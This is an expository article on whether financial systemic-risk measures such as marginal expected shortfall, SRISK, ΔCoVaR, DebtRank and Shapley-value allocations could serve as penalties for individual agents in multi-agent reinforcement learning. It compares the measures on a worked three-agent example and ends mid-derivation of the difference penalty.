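# Systemic-risk measures as reward signals for individual agents in multi-agent learning

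## Background: credit assignment and systemic risk

Financial economists and bank regulators use systemic-risk measures to estimate how much one institution adds to the risk that a large part of the financial system will fail at once. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour in response to the reward it receives. In both fields, a group can fail even when every member does its own job reasonably well, and preventing another failure requires working out how much each member contributed. It is an open question whether systemic-risk measures could serve as rewards or penalties for individual learning programs.

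### Agents, rewards and noise

An agent is a program that observes part of its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, and training repeatedly adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) uses traffic lights as its example. Each junction is an agent that observes the queues on its own approaches. Its policy, which is learned rather than written by hand, determines whether it switches the lights or extends the current phase. Its reward might be the reduction in waiting time.

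Many methods in this field are policy gradient methods. After a batch of trial runs, they adjust the policy slightly in the direction that would have raised the reward in those runs. This direction, the gradient, is estimated from a finite sample, so it is noisy. The noisier it is, the more runs the agent needs.

Now put the junctions on a congested road. A queue that refuses to clear may come from the junction's own timing, from a neighbour upstream that releases too many cars, or from a lack of room downstream, and the junction cannot tell which. A designer who cares about the whole city could pay every junction the same reward, say the fall in total delay. On average this points each policy the right way. But each junction now sees its own effect mixed with everyone else's. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the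 variance of one agent's gradient estimate, for N agents, approximately as

σ²(self) + (N − 1) · σ²(others)

where the first term comes from the agent's own experimenting and the second from everybody else's. If all agents contribute equally, an agent in a group of 100 gets 99% of its noise from the other 99, and the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows in step with the group. The growth can be worse than that. In a toy game with yes-or-no choices, *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, which Lowe and colleagues (2017) wrote, shows the chance of a step in the right direction falling exponentially with the number of agents, though the game is, by the paper's own admission, somewhat artificial.

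### Dividing the credit

Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result. One standard remedy is the difference reward, which Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. For agent i it is

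Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with i's action replaced by cᵢ)

The difference reward for agent i is Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ), where G is the reward of the whole system, a is the list of all agents' actions, and (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) is the same list with agent i's action replaced by a reference action cᵢ, a harmless default. The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also cancels much of what the other agents did, which makes agent i's own effect easier to see. If G measures risk instead of reward, the same subtraction gives a difference penalty.

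Wolpert and colleagues tested this on 168 agents who each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at six visitors. Because there are far too many agents to put six on every night, the best outcome has six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. Agents with the difference reward found this arrangement. In a typical example, after 2,000 weeks, their nights were worth a total of 13.05 a week, against 6.01 for agents with the shared reward. Agents with the shared reward eventually reached the optimum, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward.

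A third scheme split each night's value equally among that night's visitors. The shares add up exactly to the total, but the scheme scored only 3.25 and its performance worsened over time. The formula explains this result, since an agent that leaves the packed night to become the seventh visitor on a good one raises its share from almost nothing to about 0.31, even though its arrival lowers the good night's value by about 0.03. The difference reward gives the newcomer that 0.03 loss as a negative reward, so it has no reason to move.

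Difference rewards require a simulator or a model of the reward to compute what would have happened if an agent had taken a reference action, and in many applications that action is hard to choose. The number of these what-if evaluations also grows with the number of agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists less computationally demanding approximations for systems with dozens of agents as one of the field's open needs.

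Counterfactual baselines avoid the hand-picked default. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduces COMA, which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward Q. The critic sees all agents' actions during training. For each agent, COMA takes the critic's estimate for the actions everyone took and subtracts the average estimate over all the actions this agent might have taken, weighting each by its probability under the agent's policy and holding the other agents' actions fixed. A positive result means the action was better than the agent's average. This needs no extra simulation, but the credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of such signals, subtracting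 a baseline leaves the expected gradient the same as under the shared reward, so it can help only by reducing noise. Baselines of this kind therefore do not change the team's training objective.

Shapley-based credit deals with a case that the difference reward handles awkwardly. Suppose two agents are each harmless alone but together cause a loss of 10. Remove either one and the loss disappears, so each gets a difference penalty of 10, and the penalties add up to 20 for a loss of 10. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, instead averages what an agent adds over every order in which the members could join. Each agent here adds 0 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so each gets 5. In general, with v(C) for the value of a group C and N members in all,

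Shapley value of i = Σ [ |C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every group C of the other members. The shares always add up to the total, an agent that never changes anything gets zero, and two agents with identical contributions get identical shares. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, built a training method on this and reported faster learning than several rivals, COMA among them. The obstacle is arithmetic. For a team of 20 there are 524,288 groups of other members to consider for each agent, so Wang and colleagues approximate the sum. Researchers keep refining the approach, for instance in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025). It does have a limit that no refinement removes: Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once agents interact, no single number per agent can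 account for the value of every possible group.

Researchers disagree about how far these remedies scale. In the bar experiment, adding agents hardly affected the difference reward, but Yang and Liu argue that credit methods of all these kinds still leave noise that grows with the number of agents. The bar result is probably due in part to the nights being separate, so that the subtraction cancels six of the seven nights. Wolpert and colleagues' theorem gives the difference reward a large advantage when removing one agent barely changes how much the others matter. This condition may not hold in a chain of failures, where removing one agent can change how much the others matter.

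### Averages and rare failures

Most of this work divides credit for average performance among agents. COMA maximises the expected total reward. Nine years later, *HySTAR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still evaluates its credit method by win rates, success rates and average rewards in simulated combat, football and traffic. An average counts rare disasters only in proportion to their probability. A failure that reduces the reward by 100 and happens once in 1,000 runs lowers the average by 0.1, so a behaviour that causes it but adds 0.2 to the reward in every run looks like an improvement. The agents will also seldom see the failure, since about four in five batches of 200 runs contain none.

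*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists credit assignment as one reason why agents with a common goal fail to coordinate. It also describes dangers that arise from the group as a whole, such as errors that spread through a network, similar agents that fail at the same time, and feedback loops like those of the 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices. Ding and Pournaras therefore call for credit assignment that takes resilience into account. In traffic control, for example, a junction that clears only its own queue can flood the next one, and after an accident it may be better to accept a local delay while the rest of the road recovers.

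### What finance means by systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a large part of a system fails together. The term comes from finance, where a survey by Benoit, Colliard and colleagues reports that many people think of it as something they can recognize only when they see it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the term to groups of AI agents, with a blackout in an AI-run power grid as one example. Joint failure differs in kind from several separate failures. *Capital Shortfall*, a paper on ranking financial firms, explains that when one lender runs short of capital, the others can take over its business, but when all of them run short at once, nobody can.

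An externality is a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. Pollution is the usual example. *Regulating Systemic Risk*, a 2008 proposal by Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, compares banks to polluters because each bank manages its own risk and ignores its effect on the risk of the system.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains the difference between finance's two common measures of large losses. Value-at-Risk is the smallest loss within a given percentage of worst cases. Expected shortfall, which machine-learning papers usually call CVaR, is the average loss in those same cases. The table gives two banks' losses, in millions, on the worst five of 100 equally likely days (the worst 5%).

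| | Five worst days | Value-at-Risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Bank B | 10, 11, 12, 13, 154 | 10 | 40 |

Value-at-Risk is the same for the two banks. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) reports that in the financial crisis, Value-at-Risk missed the extreme losses hidden in top-rated slices of repackaged debt. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* discusses another defect, which is that the Value-at-Risk of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate figures. A bank that manages its risk this way may therefore see no benefit in diversifying. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced Value-at-Risk with expected shortfall in its rules for trading losses. The current text, published by the Bank for International Settlements, requires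 banks' models to average over the worst 2.5% of cases.

Unlike value-at-risk, expected shortfall accounts for the size of losses beyond the threshold. But a bank can compute it from its own losses alone, so it does not by itself measure systemic risk.

### From safe banks to a safe system

Before the crisis of 2007–2009, bank regulation focused mainly on whether each bank was safe. The crisis showed that the safety of individual banks does little to guarantee the safety of the financial system. In the book chapter that followed their 2008 proposal, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2009) describe institutions that had bought securities and loan portfolios with almost no asset-specific risk but a great deal of shared risk. Each institution looked sound on its own, but a general market fall hit them all. They proposed making each firm pay for its contribution to systemic risk through higher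 capital requirements, a tax, or compulsory insurance.

VanHoose (2011) notes that central banks and economists had studied systemic risk for more than four decades, but that governments' interest in regulating it explicitly was new. In 2010 the Obama administration proposed a "crisis responsibility fee" for banks, and the International Monetary Fund argued for a systemic-risk levy. Such charges require a measure of each firm's systemic risk, and economists developed several, including marginal expected shortfall, CoVaR, SRISK and the network measure DebtRank.

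Charging each bank for the risk it adds to the financial system closely resembles a difference penalty. But a measure that ranks banks well on past data may still be a poor training signal, because training selects for whatever behaviour improves the measure. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong when a measure is used this way.

1. It rewards what lowers system risk. If an agent changes its behaviour and its penalty falls, the risk of the whole should fall too. Plausible rewards fail this. Ben-Gal and Tong consider two language models that both answer a question correctly, with a router that picks the first one's answer 80% of the time. Paying whichever model the router picks gives the first an average of 0.8, although the system would do just as well without it. That model can earn more by displacing its partner.

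2. It can be estimated from the runs or records that a trainer actually has. Rare failures make this hard: the worst 2.5% of 1,000 runs is 25 runs, and the agent's own effect has to show through the noise in those 25. There is some tension with the previous test, because, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports, rewards in general cannot be perfectly aligned with the system's goal and also perfectly free of other agents' noise for everyone.

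3. It is hard to game. An agent should not be able to lower the measure and leave the risk where it was. Bank B above shows the danger: under a charge on Value-at-Risk, it could let its worst loss grow from 14 to 154 and pay nothing more.

4. It still works when every agent responds to it. The guarantee behind the difference reward covers a change by one agent while the rest stay put, and in training they all move at once. The equal shares in the bar experiment are a warning here. They met a condition that sounds entirely reasonable, that any change which benefits every agent also benefits the whole, and the agents still crowded the good nights until hardly any value was left to share.

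## The finance measures and a worked example

The measures that economists developed after the financial crisis each turn losses into one number per member, but these numbers can differ widely for the same member. A system of three agents can show this and is small enough to work through by hand.

### Three agents, four states

| State | Probability | A loses | B loses | C loses | System loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
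| Calm | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common shock | 5% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| C fails and the failure spreads | 3% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| A fails alone | 2% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The table does not show that the third state would be calm without C. A and B lose a combined 16 in that state only because C's failure spreads to them.

As the measure of system risk, take the expected shortfall of the worst 10% of cases. The three states with losses add up to exactly 10%, so it is

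(5 × 16 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 16

### What a member suffers when the system is in distress

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is a member's average loss in the cases that are worst for the whole system. Acharya and colleagues took the idea from risk management inside banks, where managers work out how much each trading desk adds to the risk of the bank, and applied it one level up, with banks in place of desks. Write the system's return R as the sum of the members' returns rᵢ, each multiplied by the member's weight yᵢ. Then

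ES = −Σ yᵢ · E[rᵢ | R is in its worst α%]

where E[x | y] is the average of x over the cases in which y holds. A slightly larger weight for member i changes this by

MESᵢ = ∂ES/∂yᵢ = −E[rᵢ | R is in its worst α%]

So MES is also the rate at which the system's expected shortfall rises as the member grows. But the derivative holds every return fixed, so MES doesn't count any extra damage that a bigger C would do to A and B.

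The losses in the example are already amounts of money, so they need no weights:

- A: (5 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 9
- B: (5 × 8 + 3 × 6) / 10 = 5.8
- C: (3 × 4) / 10 = 1.2

They add up to 16, as they must.

MES is easy to estimate because it needs only share prices. Acharya and colleagues take the worst 5% of market days in a year, about 12 trading days, and average a firm's return over them. Bear Stearns, the first major US financial firm to fail in the crisis, had an average loss of 3.15% on such days as of June 2007, the third highest among the large firms they list.

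Those days were bad, but they were not crises. What their theory calls for is the systemic expected shortfall (SES), the capital a bank can expect to lack when the banking system as a whole is short of it:

SESᵢ = E[ z·aᵢ − wᵢ | W < z·A ]

Here aᵢ is the bank's assets and wᵢ its capital, A and W are the totals for all banks, and z is the fraction of assets that capital should cover. Acharya and colleagues derive SES mainly from how thinly capitalised the bank is at the start and from its MES, which they scale up because a crisis is worse than an ordinary bad day.

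SRISK is a close relative that anyone can calculate from share prices and published accounts. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define it as the capital a firm is expected to lack after a severe market fall:

SRISKᵢ = k·Dᵢ − (1 − k)·Wᵢ·(1 − LRMESᵢ)

Dᵢ is the firm's debt, Wᵢ is now the market value of its shares, and k is the fraction of its assets that it should hold as capital, set at 8%. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its share value that the firm would lose in the market fall. The formula assumes that the firm cannot renegotiate its debts in a crisis, so shareholders bear the whole loss.

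The researcher chooses how severe a market fall to assume. Brownlees and Engle use a drop of more than 10% within a month, while Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, use 40% over six months. Falls this large are rare in any record, so Brownlees and Engle fit a model of daily returns in which volatility and correlation change over time, simulate many possible paths, and average the firm's return over the paths in which the market falls far enough.

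For the three agents, SRISK requires balance sheets. Suppose A has capital of 10, B of 12 and C of 4, so that A and C fail when their capital is gone, and suppose each owes nine times its capital. Let the worst 10% of cases stand in for the market fall. The agents' capital then shrinks on average by their MES, and SRISK is

- A: 0.08 × 90 − 0.92 × (10 − 9) = 6.3
- B: 0.08 × 108 − 0.92 × (12 − 5.8) = 2.9
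- C: 0.08 × 36 − 0.92 × (4 − 1.2) = 0.3

The order is the same as for MES, but different debt levels can change it. If C owed 120 instead of 36, its SRISK would be 7.0, the highest of the three, even with the same losses in the table.

For the whole system, Brownlees and Engle add up the positive SRISK values and ignore firms with capital to spare, since spare capital is hard to move to failing firms in a crisis. They rank firms by their percentage share of this total. In a research note, the Federal Reserve (2020) objects that each firm's own average still offsets shortfalls in some crises with surpluses in others. If a firm would be short by 10 in half of all crises and have 10 to spare in the other half, its SRISK is zero, although its average shortfall is 5 when surpluses count as zero. The objection seems right, because a surplus in one crisis does not cover a shortfall in another. The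 note proposes a corrected version, SRISKv2.

### What accompanies a member's distress

CoVaR turns the condition round. It is the system's loss threshold given that one member is in distress, and ΔCoVaR is how far that exceeds the threshold when the member is in its normal state. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, define it through the probability

Pr( system loss ≤ CoVaRᵢ | loss of i = VaRᵢ ) = q

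where q is usually 95% or 99% and VaRᵢ is the member's own Value-at-Risk at the same level. Then

ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaRᵢ (i at its VaR) − CoVaRᵢ (i at its median)

They estimate it from weekly share returns of 1,823 US financial institutions between 1971 and 2013. An ordinary regression draws a line through the average of the data. A quantile regression at 99% instead draws a line that 99% of the system's losses stay below. If β is the slope of that line against the member's losses,

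ΔCoVaRᵢ = β · (VaRᵢ − median loss of i)

With a slope of 0.4, a bank that loses nothing in a typical week and 15% in a bad one has a ΔCoVaR of 6 percentage points. At the 99% level, even the longest history in the data has only about 22 weeks beyond the threshold.

With only four states, thresholds jump about too much to be useful, so for the three agents it is easier to take a simple relative of CoVaR, the mean system loss in the states where the agent itself has a loss:

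- A: (5 × 16 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 16
- B: (5 × 16 + 3 × 20) / 8 = 17.5
- C: 20

This ranking is the reverse of the MES ranking. Subtracting the mean system loss when the agent has no loss, as ΔCoVaR would, gives 16, 17.3 and 19.0 and does not change the order.

The reversal depends on the choice of condition, however. C has a loss in 3% of cases and A in 10%, so "has a loss" is a much rarer event for C. Adrian and Brunnermeier condition on an event that is equally likely for every member. Otherwise, they point out, a cautious institution can look dangerous simply because the condition is more extreme for it. If each agent's distress means its own worst 3% of cases, the figures become 16 for A, 16 for B and 20 for C. If it means the worst 10%, most of C's "distress" consists of cases where C loses nothing, and the figures are 16 for A, about 14.0 for B and about 6.7 for C, the same order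 as under MES. Anyone using this kind of measure on agents that fail rarely would have to choose the percentage carefully.

Adrian and Brunnermeier compare the two directions using the example of a venture capital firm whose returns are mostly firm-specific noise. A financial crisis will probably hurt the firm, so a measure that starts from the crisis gives it a high score. Its ΔCoVaR, which starts from the firm's own bad weeks, is low because those weeks are almost unrelated to how the rest of the system is doing. Adrian and Brunnermeier think the low score is the right one. They call the crisis-first version of their measure Exposure-ΔCoVaR and classify MES as crisis-first too.

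Acharya and colleagues answer that a ranking should compare firms under the same condition. MES does this by evaluating every firm in the same market-wide crisis, while ΔCoVaR conditions on each firm's own distress. They also object that, under certain assumptions about returns, ΔCoVaR rates two firms with the same market correlation as equally dangerous, even if one is far more volatile.

The formulas bear this out. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, prove that if correlation captures all the dependence between a firm and the market,

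MESᵢ = βᵢ × expected shortfall of the market

where βᵢ here is the firm's ordinary market beta, its correlation with the market times its volatility divided by the market's. With normally distributed returns, ΔCoVaR is instead proportional to the correlation times the volatility of the system. Double a firm's volatility and keep its correlation the same, and its MES doubles while its ΔCoVaR stays put. In data on large US financial firms from 2000 to 2010, Benoit and colleagues found that on most days not one firm was in the top ten of MES, SRISK and ΔCoVaR at once.

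If one large bank is split into ten identical smaller ones, each has the same ΔCoVaR as the original. Adrian and Brunnermeier want this property because ten small banks with the same positions are dangerous as a herd even if none of them is dangerous alone. But the ten scores add up to ten times the original score for the same total risk, which matters if banks are charged according to ΔCoVaR. Adrian and Brunnermeier also multiply each score by the bank's size, which removes this distortion, but the results still don't add up to the risk of the system.

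DebtRank also starts from a member's distress, but it runs on a map of who owes what to whom and needs no record of past losses. Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, describe it as the fraction of the network's economic value that one bank's distress or default could affect. The calculation goes in rounds. Each bank j has a distress level hⱼ between 0 and 1. The failing bank starts at 1 and all others at 0. In each round, banks that have just come under distress pass it on to their lenders:

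new hⱼ = min( 1, hⱼ + Σ Wᵢⱼ · hᵢ ), with Wᵢⱼ = min( 1, Lᵢⱼ / Cⱼ )

Lᵢⱼ is what bank i owes bank j, and Cⱼ is j's capital. A loan worth half the lender's capital therefore passes on half the borrower's distress. Each bank passes distress on only once, so the same loss cannot circle round the network and grow. At the end,

DebtRank of i = Σ vⱼ · hⱼ, over all banks j other than i

where vⱼ is bank j's share of the total value.

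Suppose A has lent C 10, B has lent C 6, and there are no other loans. If C fails, A loses all its capital (10/10 = 1) and B loses half (6/12 = 0.5). If we measure value by capital, which totals 26 across the system, C's DebtRank is (10 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 26 = 0.62. A and B owe nothing within the system, so their DebtRanks are zero.

Poledna and Thurner multiply each bank's DebtRank by its probability of default and by the total value, then add up the results to get an expected loss for the system. Here that is 0.03 × 0.62 × 26, or 0.48, which is a 3% chance of A and B losing 16. The common shock adds nothing to this figure, although its expected loss is 0.8. Poledna and Thurner assume that reasons for joint default other than contagion are comparatively small, and note that extra terms can cover them if the correlations are known. That assumption would be a bad one for a system of similar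 agents that make the same mistake at the same time.

They also run the calculation with and without a single loan, which gives a difference penalty for that transaction instead of for a whole bank. In data on a national interbank market, loans of the same size differed by a factor of a thousand in how much they added to the expected loss. These calculations require the full table of loans between banks, which many central banks have but most outsiders do not.

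### Association and cause

MES and SRISK measure how badly a member does when the system is in distress, and ΔCoVaR measures how much higher the system's risk is when a member is in distress. All three measure association, so none of them shows what the member caused.

The same table of losses could also arise if a hidden fault hit all three agents at once in the third state. Removing C would then save only C's own loss of 4. MES, SRISK and the mean system loss given an agent's own loss would not change, because they depend only on the losses. But C would add 1.2 to the system's expected shortfall, compared with 6 in the original case, and no amount of loss data could show which case holds.

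Descriptions of the measures often blur the difference between losing in a crisis and contributing to it. NYU Stern, which publishes SRISK rankings, describes the firms with the highest shares of total SRISK as both the biggest losers in a crisis and the biggest contributors to it. The model of Acharya and colleagues offers an argument for this. In it, the economy suffers in proportion to the banking system's total capital shortfall, so a bank's own shortfall is part of the harm by definition. But a bank's score does not include the shortfalls it causes at other banks, and in the example the biggest loser, A, harms nobody else.

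Adrian and Brunnermeier are more careful about ΔCoVaR. They write that it picks up common exposures as well as spillovers, and that it can miss spillovers that other institutions have already acted to protect themselves against. They argue that causal statements are possible only within a specific model, and that ΔCoVaR should not be a target for regulators or guide systemic taxes.

Difference penalties, Shapley values and DebtRank all require such a model, because someone has to specify what would happen without the member or how its failure would spread. A trainer with a simulator has an advantage over a bank regulator, because the trainer can rerun the third state without C and observe the result.

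### Taking members out

The next table gives the losses of every possible group of agents, with the others absent. In groups without C, the loss in the third state is zero.

| Group | Common shock (5%) | C's failure (3%) | A's failure (2%) | Expected shortfall, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A and B | 16 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 8 | 14 | 10 | 10.2 |
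| B and C | 8 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| All three | 16 | 20 | 10 | 16 |

An agent's difference penalty is the last row minus the row without it:

- A: 16 − 7 = 9
- B: 16 − 10.2 = 5.8
- C: 16 − 10 = 6

For A and B this equals MES, because removing either one leaves the others' losses unchanged. For C it is five times MES. The three penalties sum to 20.8, which is 4.8 too much, because they include the loss from contagion (3 × 16 / 10 = 4.8) twice, once for A and B, who bear it, and once for C, who causes it.

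*The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) uses the Shapley value to divide system risk without counting any of it twice. The calculation requires the risk of every group, which the table above gives. The next table shows how much risk each agent adds in each order of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
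| A, C, B | 6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Average | 7.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The averages sum to 16. Compared with MES, A's share is 1.5 lower, B's is 0.9 lower, and C's is 2.4 higher. The Shapley value therefore assigns half of the 4.8 cost of contagion to C and the other half to its victims, A and B.

Drehmann and Tarashev (2011) explain why in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, which compares two ways of dividing the same expected shortfall. Their "participation approach", which covers MES, puts the risk of an interbank loan entirely on the lender, since the lender suffers the loss. Their "generalised contribution approach" splits it equally between lender and borrower. Both are Shapley values, but they differ in what they assume about a group when some members are missing. If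 the remaining members' losses stay as they were in the full system's worst cases, the Shapley value equals MES. If the losses are recalculated for each group, as in the table above, leaving out a bank also removes the contagion it causes. So a designer who uses the Shapley value still has to make the most important decision, which is how to calculate losses when members are missing.

An equal split is debatable. It penalizes C by 3.6 for adding 6 to the system's risk, and it penalizes A and B for half of the damage that C does to them. One could defend this if A and B chose to lend to C, but not if they had no choice.

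The method needs a lot of data. Tarashev and colleagues apply it to 20 large banks, using a model to turn each bank's size, probability of default and exposure to common risks into a distribution of losses for every group of banks.

In one of their experiments on invented banking systems, 20 equal banks form two groups of ten. As the first group's exposure to a common risk rises from 0.3 to 0.7, with the other group's staying at 0.5, the first group's share of system risk goes from 44% to 60%. In another, three big banks make up 40% of the system. They account for 43% of system risk when the rest consists of 5 small banks and 68% when it consists of 25 smaller ones, although the big banks themselves have not changed. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016), in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, later proved that a bank's share grows more than in proportion to its size, all else being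 equal. A learning agent's penalty can rise because the rest of the system was reorganised, and the agent cannot learn anything useful from that.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MES | 9 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 16 |
| SRISK (with the assumed debts) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Mean system loss given own loss | 16 | 17.5 | 20 | no meaning |
| DebtRank (with the assumed loans) | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | no meaning |
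| Difference penalty | 9 | 5.8 | 6 | 20.8 |
| Shapley value | 7.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 16 |

### Axioms for system risk

A more abstract literature starts from the properties that any sensible measure of system risk should have. It treats the system as a list X of random losses, one per agent, and asks which functions ρ(X) deserve the name of a risk measure. Much of it concerns finance, but Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, have energy networks, logistics and teams of robots in mind as well. They require four properties:

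1. Convexity. Mixing two plans is never riskier than the average of their separate risks: ρ(αX + (1 − α)Y) ≤ αρ(X) + (1 − α)ρ(Y), for α between 0 and 1.
2. Monotonicity. If every agent loses at least as much under X as under Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
3. Translation. Adding the same certain loss a to every agent adds a fixed multiple of a to the risk: ρ(X + a·1) = ρ(X) + a·ρ(1), where 1 stands for a loss of one unit by every agent.
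4. Positive homogeneity. Multiplying all losses by a positive number t multiplies the risk by t.

The expected shortfall of the three agents' total loss satisfies all four. Adding 1 to everybody's loss, for instance, always adds 3.

Almen and Dentcheva prove that any measure with these properties (and a technical continuity condition) equals the largest weighted average loss over a certain set of weightings of the cases and agents. For expected shortfall at 10%, a weighting may make any case up to ten times as likely as it really is, and the weighting with the largest average loss puts all its weight on the three bad states. Under that weighting, A contributes 9 to the result, B 5.8 and C 1.2. This form of the measure therefore gives a division among the members, which is MES. That makes MES mathematically natural, but the axioms treat the losses as given and include nothing about who caused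 them.

There are two ways to build such a measure. One adds up the agents' losses in each case and then measures the risk of the total. The other measures each agent's risk and then combines the results. For A, B and C, the two methods happen to agree at 10% but differ at 5%. The worst 5% of system losses average 18.4, while the agents' own worst 5% average 10, 8 and 2.4, which sum to 20.4. The second method gives a higher figure because the agents' worst losses do not all occur in the same cases.

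Almen and Dentcheva prefer to measure first when the agents hold confidential information, because each agent then has to report only its own risk, not its losses. They test this on a disaster relief problem in which a central authority distributes resources and local managers decide how to use them. But a measure built only from separate risk figures cannot show whether failures coincide, which is central to systemic risk. Suppose two agents each lose 10 in 5% of cases. If they lose at the same time, the expected shortfall of their total in the worst 5% is 20; if they lose at different times, it is 10. Measuring first and adding gives 20 in both cases. The system would need another term to account for coinciding failures.

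Another group of papers defines system risk as the amount of money that would make the system acceptably safe. Feng, Min and Fouque (2022), in *Deep Learning for Systemic Risk Measures*, compare two versions:

ρ(X) = smallest m such that Λ(X) + m is acceptable

ρ(X) = smallest m₁ + … + m_N such that Λ(X + m) is acceptable

In these formulas, X stands for the members' financial positions, with losses negative, and Λ is a function that combines them into one result for the system. In the first formula, the money is added after the losses have combined, like a bailout. In the second, each member gets its own amount mᵢ before the losses combine. The difference can be large if Λ includes contagion. In the third state of the example, making up the losses afterwards takes 20, but 4 given to C in advance would have stopped the failure from spreading.

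Feng and colleagues let each member's amount depend on what happens, as long as the total is fixed from the start. A formula for the solution is known only in special cases, so they train a neural network that takes the members' positions as input and outputs a payment to each. The training objective penalises variation in the total and failure to meet the required level of safety. Where an exact solution exists, the network came very close to it. A second calculation finds the weights for valuing these uncertain payments today, and the value of each member's payment is its share of system risk. The shares add up to the total, a requirement that this literature calls full allocation.

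These papers also call their shares "fair", but they define the word differently. For Drehmann and Tarashev, fairness means that any two members affect each other's share equally. In the example, C's presence raises A's Shapley value from 6 to 7.5, and A's presence raises C's from 2.1 to 3.6, so both effects are 1.5. *Multivariate Systemic Risk Measures and Computation by Deep Learning Algorithms* (Doldi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition closer to a market equilibrium. In its model, the members' interests depend on each other, and an allocation is fair if, with the other banks' payments held fixed, no different payment of the same value to a given bank would increase the system's shared utility. A bank could accept such a share as reasonable. But the risks in X are fixed before the calculation begins, so the model cannot represent a bank that changes how much risk it takes in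 response to its share.

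## Theory: which measures give the right incentive

The size of each member's number matters when a measure only describes risk, but when the measure is used to penalize an agent's reward, the incentive depends on how that number changes with the agent's actions. For example, an agent that receives a penalty of 9 whatever it does learns nothing from the penalty.

Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, apply this as a check on measures for banks. If a bank changes in a way that raises the risk of the system, its own measure should rise, and should not fall relative to other banks' measures. In one test, they simulate 50 equal banks, one of which is infectious. When the shock specific to that bank is among the worst 5% of cases, a fraction of it passes to all the others. Raising that fraction from zero to about three-quarters leaves the infectious bank's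 ΔCoVaR unchanged, because until then the system's very worst outcomes on this bank's bad days come from market-wide falls. ΔCoVaR is even higher for the infected banks than for the infectious one. Under a charge based on ΔCoVaR, the infectious bank could cut its spillovers from 70% to zero and still pay the same.

A charge based on a systemic-risk measure also changes the system being measured. The approaches behind MES and CoVaR don't account for this effect, so *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) calls them "insensitive".

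### Why the difference penalty works

Let R(a) be the risk of the system when the agents take the actions a. The difference penalty of agent i is

Pᵢ(a) = R(a) − R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where cᵢ is its reference action and a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions. Now let agent i switch from aᵢ to bᵢ while the others carry on as before. Its penalty changes by

[R(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] = R(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

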